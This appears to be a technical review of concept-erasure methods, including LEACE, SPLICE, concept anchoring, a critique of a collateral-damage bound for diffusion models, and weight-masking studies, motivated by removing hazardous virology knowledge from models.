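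They also erased part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of larger language models, which caused far more damage. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 0.69. Almost every subject depends on grammar, so deleting content that many concepts share would be expected to have roughly this effect. But the damage also depended on the method. SAL, an older technique that meets the same condition without adjusting for correlations between activations, raised the loss to 3.24. Someone who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on part of speech.

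The zero-covariance condition requires removing every covariance, however weak. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the erasure target is a vector with as many dimensions as the representation. The covariance matrix Σ_xz is invertible, so PΣ_xz = 0 only if P = 0, and LEACE deletes the whole representation even though some of the covariances are small. Erasing a single label for virology removes one dimension, but erasing a separate label for each of thousands of facts about viruses could require removing more dimensions than a layer has.

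### Keeping the covariance with a second label

Virology texts usually contain other biology, and this correlation changes what LEACE deletes. Suppose the activations in the two-vector example are x = αa + βb plus noise, where α and β are the amounts of virology and other biology in a text. If α and β are independent, the covariance of x with α points along a. If they have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance points along a + 0.5b, so erasing virology also removes some of the signal for other biology.

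In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) measured this effect in the biographies. They erased gender and recorded how much covariance remained between BERT's activations and whether the person was a professor. In one version of the data, the two labels matched 90% of the time, so most professors were men and most of the others were women. LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and SAL preserved 0.1%.

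Their alternative, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), adds a second condition for a label y that should survive:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The map that meets both conditions with the smallest average change is

$$P_{\text{SPLICE}} = W^{+}V\,(U^{\top}V)^{-1}\,U^{\top}W.$$

The columns of U span the whitened directions that are orthogonal to the covariance with z. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with y and the directions orthogonal to both covariances. When the two whitened covariances are orthogonal, SPLICE and LEACE are the same map.

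A solution exists only if the whitened covariances with z and y have no direction in common. For two yes-or-no labels, this means that the two covariance vectors must not be parallel. If they were, P would have to send the same vector to zero and leave it unchanged. Overlap on its own is no obstacle. In the two-vector example with independent α and β, the covariances point along a and b, which have a cosine of 0.64, and this map erases one and keeps the other:

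$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{a\cdot w}\,a, \qquad w = a - 0.64\,b$$

This operation sends a to zero and leaves b unchanged, because b is orthogonal to w. It is an oblique projection, meaning that the direction it removes is not orthogonal to the subspace it keeps.

This map keeps b at full length but multiplies the noise in a reading of b by 1.30, so it doesn't avoid the 41% loss. Projecting out a orthogonally leaves the noise unchanged and shrinks b to 0.77 of its length. The ratio of signal to noise is 0.77 in both cases. Holstege and colleagues prove a more general result. If two projections send the same directions to zero, linear readouts retrained after each, without a penalty on large weights, make identical predictions. The linear information lost depends on which directions a projection deletes, and making the projection oblique doesn't recover any of it.

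The choice of projection matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a finished language model. An oblique projection keeps the surviving concept in the directions those layers already use. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama models with sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how strongly the next word, "he" or "she", depended on how male the profession is by stereotype (as with "plumber") and how male it is by definition (as with "waiter" rather than "waitress"). They tried to erase the stereotype and keep the definition.

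In the intact Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, each additional unit of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for each unit of the definitional score fell from 15.7 to 12.1 after LEACE but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore didn't preserve the model's behaviour even though it preserved the covariance, since reliance on the definition rose by about half. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the definitional multiplier fell from 19.0 to 13.4 after SPLICE and to 7.7 after LEACE.

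SPLICE meets its two conditions even when this requires large changes to the activations. When Holstege and colleagues tested Llama 2 on identifying which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLICE worked less well as they applied it to more layers. They suggest that preserving the covariance with 40 professions at once may have been too demanding. They have no theory of when preserving covariance improves performance.

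### What linear guarantees leave open

Linear guarding equalises group means, but other differences can remain. Suppose one activation is always 0 for ordinary texts, while for virology texts it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, so both groups have a mean of 0. A readout that checks whether the activation is zero identifies every virology text. Even without this check, the raw activation is higher for a randomly chosen virology text than for an ordinary one 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out both problems and therefore tests erased representations with small neural networks as well as linear readouts.

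The groups can still differ in variance after LEACE, so *MANCE* (2026) adds a second projection that removes the two directions in which their variances differ most. Other nonlinear traces of the concept can remain. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear readout without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

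Stronger erasure also tends to remove more useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase nonlinear traces gradually and track how much useful information disappears. Their method preserved more of it in representations from more capable models, where the relevant properties were already better separated. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can survive complete erasure, but its method requires the representation to take finitely many values with a known distribution.

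A linear guarantee can also fail for linear readouts if the mix of texts changes. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, erasure requires P(a + 0.5b) = 0, so Pa = −0.5Pb. Virology still affects the activations, but across the whole dataset the biology that tends to accompany it cancels its effect. Among texts with the same amount of other biology, this cancellation doesn't occur, and a linear readout can detect virology again. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by fitting separate readouts within each class of the task that should survive.

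The biographies seem to show the same effect. Belrose and colleagues compared how often the profession classifier was correct for men and for women in the same profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose back to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

Hazardous knowledge poses a further difficulty because the theory concerns labels. A network may still be able to predict the next words of a virology text even if no linear readout can tell that the text is about virology. Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with measurements of how the model's behaviour changes. LEACE also edits activations rather than parameters, so anyone who has the parameters can undo the erasure by skipping that edit.

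### Reserving a direction during training

All these methods work with whatever geometry training has produced. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead chose a direction for one concept before training and then deleted the parameters associated with it. They used this method to try to remove the concept of red from a very small autoencoder, which takes the red, green and blue values of a colour, compresses them into a code of four or five numbers, and rebuilds the colour. The network scales every code to length 1.

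Two terms in the loss, besides the reconstruction error, shaped the codes. One pushed apart codes that were nearly identical. The other applied only to examples with the label "red" and pulled their codes z towards the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0):

$$\text{anchor loss} = 1 - z\cdot v$$

About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. The labels were deliberately unreliable, and even pure red received one only 8% of the time. In the main experiment, about 108 additional labelled examples confined vivid colours to the first two axes, which arranged them in a colour wheel.

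Fraser and Wielopolski first suppressed red by projecting v out of the codes while the network was running. They predicted that red would come out as middle grey, with RGB values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so each value would be off by 0.5, and the mean squared error would be 0.5² = 1/4.

The measured error was 0.28, and the network produced a dark grey. Without the constraint on vivid colours, the error was 0.23. The network produced lime and purple, whose codes were orthogonal to red's, as accurately as before.

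Each colour's error rose in proportion to the square of its similarity to red. Projecting out v changes a code by an amount equal to its cosine with v. If the output changes roughly in proportion, the squared error grows with the square of the cosine, as in the 41% loss to b. The measured errors fit this pattern closely (R² = 0.99), although Fraser and Wielopolski used a similarity score based on hue, saturation and brightness instead of the cosine.

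They then tried to remove red permanently by zeroing the weights that write to the first axis and the weights that read from it. The error for red rose by 0.33, but the error for cyan, the opposite of red, rose by 0.34. The network represented the two colours at opposite ends of the same axis, much as the toy models of superposition store two features in opposite directions, so zeroing the weights removed both ends. Suppression had spared cyan because it acted only on colours with a positive cosine similarity to red.

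To reserve the first axis for red, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a five-dimensional version with two repulsive terms that applied to every example. One penalised any use of that axis, and the other penalised codes that pointed opposite to red. The axis penalty was strong early in training, to clear the axis of other colours, and then faded so that the anchor could draw red onto it.

| Change in error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple and greys |
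|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, weights zeroed | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, weights zeroed | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected error for red after zeroing the weights was 1/3. The network rescales the damaged code to length 1, so it points somewhere else on the sphere, and Fraser and Wielopolski assumed the result would be a random colour. Each squared difference then averages 1/3, close to the measured 0.34.

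These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Across all the runs, the score for how closely the damage followed similarity to red averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression in the first design and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for zeroing weights in the design with repulsion. A single training run could therefore produce a much less selective deletion than the table shows.

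Reserving the axis protected cyan, which had shared red's axis but had no meaningful connection to red. It did not protect colours that resemble red, whose errors still rose with their similarity to red, now following the cube of that similarity. If virology behaved like red, this method might protect an unrelated subject that happened to share its direction, but removing virology would still damage molecular biology, which is related to it as orange is to red.

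Another of their experiments confined vivid colours to two shared axes, without anchoring red, and then zeroed the weights for both axes. Red, lime, cyan and purple all lost their hue, with errors between 0.16 and 0.33, while black, white and grey were unaffected. The vivid colours kept mainly their lightness or darkness.

Fraser and Wielopolski report no relearning test and warn that a deleted concept may leave traces. Before rescaling, for example, codes for red might be unusually short, which would reveal that something was missing.

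Fraser and Wielopolski have not tried the method on a transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes directly to later layers, so information about a concept could bypass the layer where an axis is reserved for that concept. Reserving dimensions would presumably also be a bigger drawback in a language model that already has more features than dimensions, and anchoring many concepts at once could make training harder. Labelling is also harder for text, because a formula can determine how red a colour is but not how much virology a passage contains. They propose labelling whole passages by their source or with an automatic classifier, and starting with transformers about the size of GPT-2.

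## Does overlap make damage to the neighbouring concept unavoidable?

In the examples so far, the more two concepts overlapped, the more removing one damaged the other. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that no method can avoid this damage in models that generate images from text. By their argument, any edit that reliably stops a model from drawing horses must also disturb concepts close to horses. The proof has a gap, but their experiments show that removing a concept usually damages its neighbours. If the proof were sound and carried over to language models, nobody could delete virology from a finished model without some minimum of harm to biology.

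### Regions, overlap and the bound

The models are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step (50 steps here). A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers pass these to the network that removes the noise. For each prompt p, Wang and colleagues take the activations of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network at step 25 and average them over the positions in the image to get a single vector, Φ(p).

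The activation region of a concept is the set of vectors Φ(p) for all prompts whose image contains the concept, according to a fixed classifier. They fatten each region by adding every point within a distance ρ of it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's fattened region that other concepts' fattened regions also cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c\neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

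An edit is ε-robust if no prompt generates the target with probability above ε. It achieves γ-preservation if it changes Φ(p) by less than γ on average over prompts for the other concepts, each of which counts equally.

The proof has two main assumptions. One is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the activation moves. If g is the probability that a prompt generates a given concept, then

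$$|g(\theta',p) - g(\theta'',p')| \le L\,\lVert \Phi_{\theta'}(p) - \Phi_{\theta''}(p')\rVert,$$

where θ′ and θ″ can each be the original or the edited model. The other assumption is that robust erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. The result is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

If κ is above 0, erasing one concept perfectly would make it impossible to preserve the others perfectly. For horses, Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81, and the steepest change they observed gives L = 0.174. With these values and ε = 0.05, the activations of other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 on average.

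### How the proof works

For a prompt that generated a horse before the edit, the proof treats the original probability of a horse as 1. After the edit, this probability is at most ε, so by the Lipschitz condition the prompt's activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The minimum displacement Δ therefore follows from the first assumption, and the second is not needed to establish it.

When a prompt for another concept produces an activation in the overlap, that activation lies in the horse's fattened region, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it too moves by at least Δ, "by continuity of the displacement field". The average displacement over all non-target prompts is then at least Δ times the fraction of those prompts whose activations fall in the overlap.

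An appendix adds a third assumption, called mass-volume regularity, that this fraction is at least κ. Multiplying κ by (1 − ε)/L gives the bound.

### A share of the target is not a share of its neighbours

κ is a fraction of the horse's region, but the proof needs a fraction of the other concepts' prompts. Suppose the horse's region has a volume of 10 and other concepts cover 8 of it, while their own regions have a total volume of 1,000. κ is 0.8, but if activations are spread evenly over those regions, only 0.8% of the other prompts fall in the overlap.

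Wang and colleagues justify the regularity assumption by supposing that activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but an even spread isn't enough. If there are N other concepts and all regions have the same volume, the fraction lies between κ/N and κ. It reaches κ only if every other concept covers the entire overlap, so the concept "teapot" would have to overlap with "horse" as much as "donkey" does.

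Their own evaluation is far from this extreme. Seven of its 64 non-target concepts are neighbours of horse, and they report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for a neighbour fell in the overlap, those prompts would make up 11% of the non-target prompts, while the proof requires 81%.

Wang and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check of the bound. When the STEREO method erased horses, activations moved by an average of 9.0 for pony, donkey and deer, but only 2.1 for castle and car. If the seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and the other 57 concepts by 2.1, the overall average would be 2.9, below the bound's minimum of about 4.3. The bound could still hold, because cats and bears may have moved more than castles, and the true L may be larger than the steepest change observed. But the gap suggests that the average over all other concepts is the wrong quantity. One could instead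 average over neighbours alone and replace κ with the fraction of their prompts that fall in the overlap, but Wang and colleagues do not report that fraction.

### Why a nearby prompt need not move

This repair leaves another problem, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the activations for horse prompts lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and those for donkey prompts on the line from (0, 0.1) to (1, 0.1). With a fattening radius of 0.3, κ is 0.82. Now suppose an edit moves every horse activation up by 0.1 and leaves every donkey activation unchanged. All the horse prompts then generate donkeys, and the donkey prompts work as before.

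This edit satisfies all three assumptions, with L = 10 and Δ = 0.1. The bound requires donkey activations to move by at least 0.082 on average, but they do not move. The displacement can even shrink continuously from 0.1 at the horse line to 0 at the donkey line. Continuity guarantees that very close points move by similar amounts, but it does not guarantee a fixed minimum movement for points up to ρ apart.

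The Lipschitz condition does imply something weaker. A prompt whose activation is at a distance r from the horse's region had a probability of at least 1 − Lr of generating a horse. After the edit this must be at most ε, so the activation moves by at least (1 − ε)/L − r. If m is the fraction of non-target prompts in the overlap, the corrected bound is

$$\gamma \ge m\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - \rho\right)$$

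whenever the bracket is positive. But in that case, every one of those prompts already had a probability above ε of generating a horse. Robust erasure has to change such prompts by definition. For a prompt that only ever generates donkeys, the corrected bound sets no minimum.

The radius in the experiments is wide enough that two concepts can overlap and still be easy to tell apart, unlike the merged features in the toy models of superposition, which no readout could separate. Wang and colleagues set the radius to the median cosine distance between the target's own activations. For horse, an activation counts as overlapping if it is within about 32 degrees of a neighbour's.

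### Erasing without moving the chosen layer

The Lipschitz condition also makes a strong assumption about how erasure works. A filter that replaces any horse in a finished image with a blank erases horses without changing any activations. No finite L satisfies the condition for such a filter, so the theorem excludes this kind of edit by assumption.

Wang and colleagues describe L as an effective constant for the whole network, which absorbs changes outside the chosen layer. But L then depends on the edit, and an edit that acts mostly outside that layer may have a large L and a very low bound. They also tested the condition only by comparing prompts within the original model, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion" or "castle", whereas the proof applies it to the same prompt before and after an edit.

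One of their methods, SEOT, changes the vectors that represent the prompt during image generation. They left it out of one set of displacement measurements because its effect on the chosen layer was too small to measure. Yet when SEOT erased castles, 98% of images from castle prompts no longer counted as castles, and the model drew neighbouring buildings 98% as reliably as before.

Even if two concepts overlap at one layer, the network may separate them at another. Across six layers, the estimate of κ ranged from 0 to 0.39 for castle and from 0.36 to 0.78 for cat. In the text encoder of FLUX, a newer image model, the same procedure gave 0 for all five main targets at every layer tested. A model that can draw both horses and donkeys on request must represent the difference somewhere, and an edit could use it.

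### Moved activations and lost concepts

The bound applies to how far activations move, but users care whether the model can still draw a donkey. Under the Lipschitz condition, a small displacement limits how much the output can change, but even a large one may leave the output unchanged, because later layers may map the old and new activations to the same result.

The measurements support this. The next table compares STEREO with ESD, a simpler fine-tuning method. Preservation is the edited model's accuracy in drawing the neighbours, as a percentage of the original model's. The displacements are much larger than those above because they come from a later layer and are not averaged over positions.

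| Method and erased concept | Displacement of neighbours | Preservation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, dog | 235.4 | 93.5 |
| STEREO, dog | 257.0 | 1.8 |
| ESD, castle | 128.4 | 83.0 |
| STEREO, castle | 75.9 | 32.0 |

For the concept "dog", the neighbouring concepts moved by similar amounts in both cases, but they were almost completely preserved in one and almost completely lost in the other. For "castle", STEREO moved the neighbours less than ESD did but damaged them far more.

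One quantitative result from Wang and colleagues seems to favour the theorem, but it combines κ from the middle layer with displacement from the later one, while the theorem uses a single layer for both. For STEREO, the displacement of the neighbours divided by this κ is nearly constant across the five targets, at 281 to 304. With Wang and colleagues' estimates of κ for the later layer, the ratio runs from 195 for castle to 651 for cat, and the rank correlation between κ and displacement drops from 0.90 to 0.60.

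A model can also fail to draw a concept it has not lost. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish edits that interfere with how a prompt guides the model from edits that make the model less likely to generate the concept even without guidance. A neighbouring concept that seems damaged could likewise be intact but hard to elicit with a prompt. A relearning test might distinguish these cases, but the six measures Wang and colleagues report do not include one.

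### Thirteen methods on five targets

The experiments are more informative than the proof. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model, using dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to give each image one of 65 labels. The erasure score is the percentage of images from prompts naming the target that CLIP did not label as the target.

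| Method | How it intervenes | Erasure | Preservation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits weights by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Acts during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
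| SAFREE | Acts during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (four targets) | Acts during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Acts during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Edits weights by formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target concept, came fairly close. STEREO searches for alternative inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses all the directions it finds, which probably explains why it erases the target thoroughly but also damages neighbouring concepts.

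Gentler methods also left more ways to generate the target concept. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that never named the target but mentioned things that usually accompany it, such as a jockey and a racetrack for a horse. The target still appeared in 24.5% of the resulting images after SEOT, compared with 3.5% after STEREO and 58.7% in the original model.

The damage was mostly confined to neighbours. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept more than 85% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts, such as cactus and jellyfish. The other, STEREO, kept 70.8%.

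Although the averages don't show it, SEOT and AdvUnlearn both cleared the two thresholds on castle, the target with the lowest κ. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, since ESD missed each by less than one point on fish, an extra target (94.5 and 79.2).

### Does the damage follow κ?

STEREO's results on the five main targets fall in exactly the order the theorem predicts. But as κ changes along the list, so does the number of neighbours that are themselves kinds of the target, going by the ordinary meanings of the words. The last column below gives this count.

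| Target | κ | Preservation under STEREO | Neighbours that are kinds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 1 of 6, if a keep counts |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 1 of 5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 4 of 7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 4 of 5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 5 of 5 |

The neighbours of dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that could no longer generate any dog would score close to 0 for preserving them, so STEREO's score of 1.81 may be a sign that it erased dog successfully. The erasure score can overstate success, because it counts dog as erased when a prompt for a dog produces an image that CLIP labels "labrador".

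Five further targets help to separate the two explanations, because nearly all of their neighbours are kinds of the target. Wang and colleagues tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose κ rises from 0.37 to 0.83. Average preservation fell at each step, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. STEREO's preservation fell from 25.1 for snake to 16.0 for car, with a slight rise at tree. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and STEREO's preservation is −0.81, so STEREO does tend to cause more damage as κ increases, though the trend is less steep than in the original five targets alone.

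ESD also cleared both thresholds on snake, scoring 97.9 for erasure and 81.3 for preservation. The preserved neighbours were anacondas, boas, cobras and other snakes, so the model had mainly stopped responding to the word "snake".

Estimates of κ also depend heavily on when and where you measure it. For castle, κ was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 10, castle looked almost as entangled as cat (0.81). The ranking of concepts was fairly stable, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking rather than the values.

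On SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion v1.4, they tested only ESD, on three targets. Preservation fell in the predicted order, from 90.9 for cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0 for castle (0.72) and 77.1 for dog (0.92). But erasure was 99 for cat and 91 for castle, so ESD, a simple method, cleared both thresholds on two targets with fairly high overlap. Erasure was only 77 for dog, which brought ESD's average erasure over the three targets to 89, just below the threshold.

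On FLUX, ESD preserved only 35.6% to 40.5% of the original accuracy on neighbours, but at least 95.3% on unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues could not test whether the damage correlated with κ, because their estimate of κ for FLUX was near 1 even for unrelated concepts such as an airplane and a teapot.

### Independent tests of image models

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested five methods on the same version of Stable Diffusion but defined target and neighbour differently. They count puppy, beagle and poodle as other names for dog that should be erased with it, and wolf, fox, jackal and dhole as neighbours that should survive.

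Erasure damaged neighbouring concepts even under this stricter definition of a neighbour. CLIP recognised 85.0% of the images of similar objects before erasure and between 64.3% and 82.7% afterwards, depending on the method. UCE preserved the neighbours best, but the target remained recognisable in 41.8% of its images. AdvUnlearn reduced this to 8.7% but preserved the neighbours worst. In the paper's examples, unrelated concepts such as a house or a hot air balloon were unaffected.

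Damage to the same neighbouring concept varies too much between methods for overlap alone to explain it. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with a method called Receler, accuracy on tigers fell from 100% to 27%. With another method, MACE, it fell only to 86%, although both methods removed cats almost equally well (5% and 7% of images remained recognisable). Any overlap between cat and tiger in this model therefore did not make a loss as large as Receler's unavoidable.

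They also tried to protect neighbouring concepts by adding them to the set that the method was set to retain. This preserved the neighbours better, though distortions remained, and the erased concept gradually came back as they added more neighbours. They report this from example images without measuring it, but Wang and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found larger losses with six methods. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for those most similar to the target. The researchers count surviving subtypes as failures, such as when the model still draws cars after "vehicle" is erased. In six categories, subtypes survived in more than 80% of cases. Wang and colleagues would score many of the same images as good preservation,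 so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

Newer methods may do better than the thirteen. *OrthoEraser* (2026) finds ordinary features that tend to be active alongside the target's and restricts the edit to directions orthogonal to them. It reports less collateral damage than earlier methods. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports the same for its projection, but the method still has a setting that trades erasure against preservation.

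### One trained model and another

For a given trained model, the proof shows only that robust erasure must change what the model generates from every prompt that had a real chance of producing the target. This matters when one concept contains another, because a model that can't generate any dogs can't generate beagles. The same would apply to a language model if some general biology questions could be answered only by giving the hazardous virology. For concepts that are related but distinct, the evidence that damage is unavoidable comes from existing methods, which have caused it consistently enough that it is sensible to expect some.

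κ is also a property of a particular trained network. The estimate for castle was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, although the meaning of the word had not changed. Even a correct bound of this form would leave open whether different training could produce a network with less overlap, which is the aim of methods that give a concept its own parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models but did not test any. A controlled test there would have to vary the entanglement of the same two subjects while keeping the erasure method fixed.

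## Finding shared weights in a trained network

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn whether it uses the same parameters for virology and general biology. Ablating parameters one at a time would reveal little, because a model has billions of them and removing any one usually makes no visible difference. Researchers instead search for a whole set of weights that a task needs. Weights, the parameters that multiply activations, make up nearly all of a network's parameters.

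### Learning a mask over frozen weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network on everything, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight has a number lᵢ, and the mask keeps the weight with probability

$$\sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}.$$

All the probabilities start at 0.9. At each step, the procedure draws a 0 or 1 for every weight, runs the masked network on a single task, and adjusts the numbers lᵢ to lower

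$$\text{task loss} + \alpha\sum_i l_i.$$

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight stays only if removing it would hurt task performance enough. A choice between 0 and 1 has no usable gradient, so the procedure uses the hard choice to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask can't rescale weights, which makes it harder to create a function that wasn't already in the network.

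A mask for task A and another for task B sort the weights into those used for A only, B only, both or neither. Csordás and colleagues measure sharing in two ways:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

IoMin and IoU can differ a lot. When the researchers trained networks to add and multiply, multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If multiplication had used all of addition's weights, IoMin would have been 1 but IoU only 0.26.

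Both measures depend on α. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, which makes the tasks seem to share more than they do, and if it is too large, the mask drops weights that matter. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on ablation and used the amount of sharing only to describe general trends.

### Two operations and two copies

The arithmetic tasks kept only the last two digits of each answer. One set of networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input to select the operation. Another set learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. Some networks were feedforward, passing information through their layers once, and others were LSTMs, which process their input in several steps.

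The researchers then inverted the masks, removing every weight that one task's mask had kept, including any that the other task also used.

| Tasks and network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task (%) | Accuracy on the other task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply, feedforward | Addition's | 13 | 69 |
| Add or multiply, feedforward | Multiplication's | 17 | 20 |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | Addition's | 2 | 6 |
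| Add or multiply, LSTM | Multiplication's | 2 | 1 |
| Two additions, feedforward | First pair's | 20 | 94 |
| Two additions, feedforward | Second pair's | 21 | 92 |
| Two additions, LSTM | First pair's | 2 | 100 |
| Two additions, LSTM | Second pair's | 2 | 99 |

Addition and multiplication shared weights that both needed, especially in the LSTM, where removing either operation destroyed the other. The two additions hardly depended on each other, even though they were the same operation. The networks had learned addition twice and stored it in two places. A language model might do the same with genetics.

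Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations were. Virology papers and biology textbooks are both given to a language model as the same tokens, so in this respect they resemble addition and multiplication. Sharing also depended on free capacity. When a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, and the weights for each task were frozen afterwards, it reused less than 20% of earlier weights until it began to run out of unused ones.

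### One sufficient set among several

Low sharing could mean the method misses shared weights. To check this, Csordás and colleagues took a network that added two pairs of numbers and edited it so that both pairs had to use the same hidden layers. The masks showed almost complete sharing in those layers. The masks were also fairly stable, since masks trained for the same image classes had an average pairwise IoU of 93%.

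Another check showed a limit of the method. The researchers removed the hidden-layer weights that the mask for one addition had kept, but left the input and output layers unmasked. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggest that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the task.

A mask identifies one set of weights that is enough for a task, but other sets may also be enough. If two masks overlap and deleting the shared weights harms neither task, the network may now be using weights that neither mask kept. Training new masks after the deletion would show which weights each task then relied on.

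### Weights for a single class

Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that image classifiers need for only one class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks with a different class left out each time. They kept the output layer's mask the same throughout, so the classifier could still output "airplane" if the activations from earlier layers favored it.

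Leaving out a class reduced accuracy on it by 40–60% in a small network and by nearly 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on other classes fell little. When airplanes were left out, the classifier tended to label airplane images as birds or ships, whose images often have a similar blue background. Leaving out cats improved accuracy on dogs and vice versa, probably because the classifier stopped confusing the two.

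This resembles deleting one concept and keeping its neighbour, but the damage to the other nine classes was small partly because each mask had learned to keep whatever they needed. The extent of the damage to the missing class is more surprising.

The removed weights may not have been exclusive to that class, although Csordás and colleagues take them to be. When a mask is trained without airplane images, removing any weight that favours the answer "airplane" can lower the loss. Some of those weights may also have helped the network recognize birds or ships, even if it could still do so without them.

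### Deleting a subroutine and testing its partner

A stricter test deletes all the weights found for one ability, including any that another ability also uses. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied this test to networks that had to combine two abilities to solve a problem. In one task, the network sees four images, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule. It could check for "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results. It could also compare each image with a learned template for the whole rule, in which case there would be no separate weights to find.

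The researchers froze a network that solved the problem and trained a mask on a version of the problem in which only "inside" mattered, with a penalty that kept the mask small. They then tested the weights the mask selected and the rest of the network separately. Some test images broke only the "inside" rule and others only the "touching" rule. If the network handled the two rules separately, the selected weights should do better on "inside" and the rest of the network should do better on "touching". If it used a template, there should be no difference.

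Lepori and colleagues repeated this for two other pairs of visual rules and for grammatical agreement, such as between "house" and "is" in "the house near the fields is on fire". They trained three copies of each network and learned three masks per rule for each copy. The results were generally in the direction expected if the rules used separate weights. But in networks trained on number and touching, only touching had a small set of weights of its own. The weights for number seemed more spread out.

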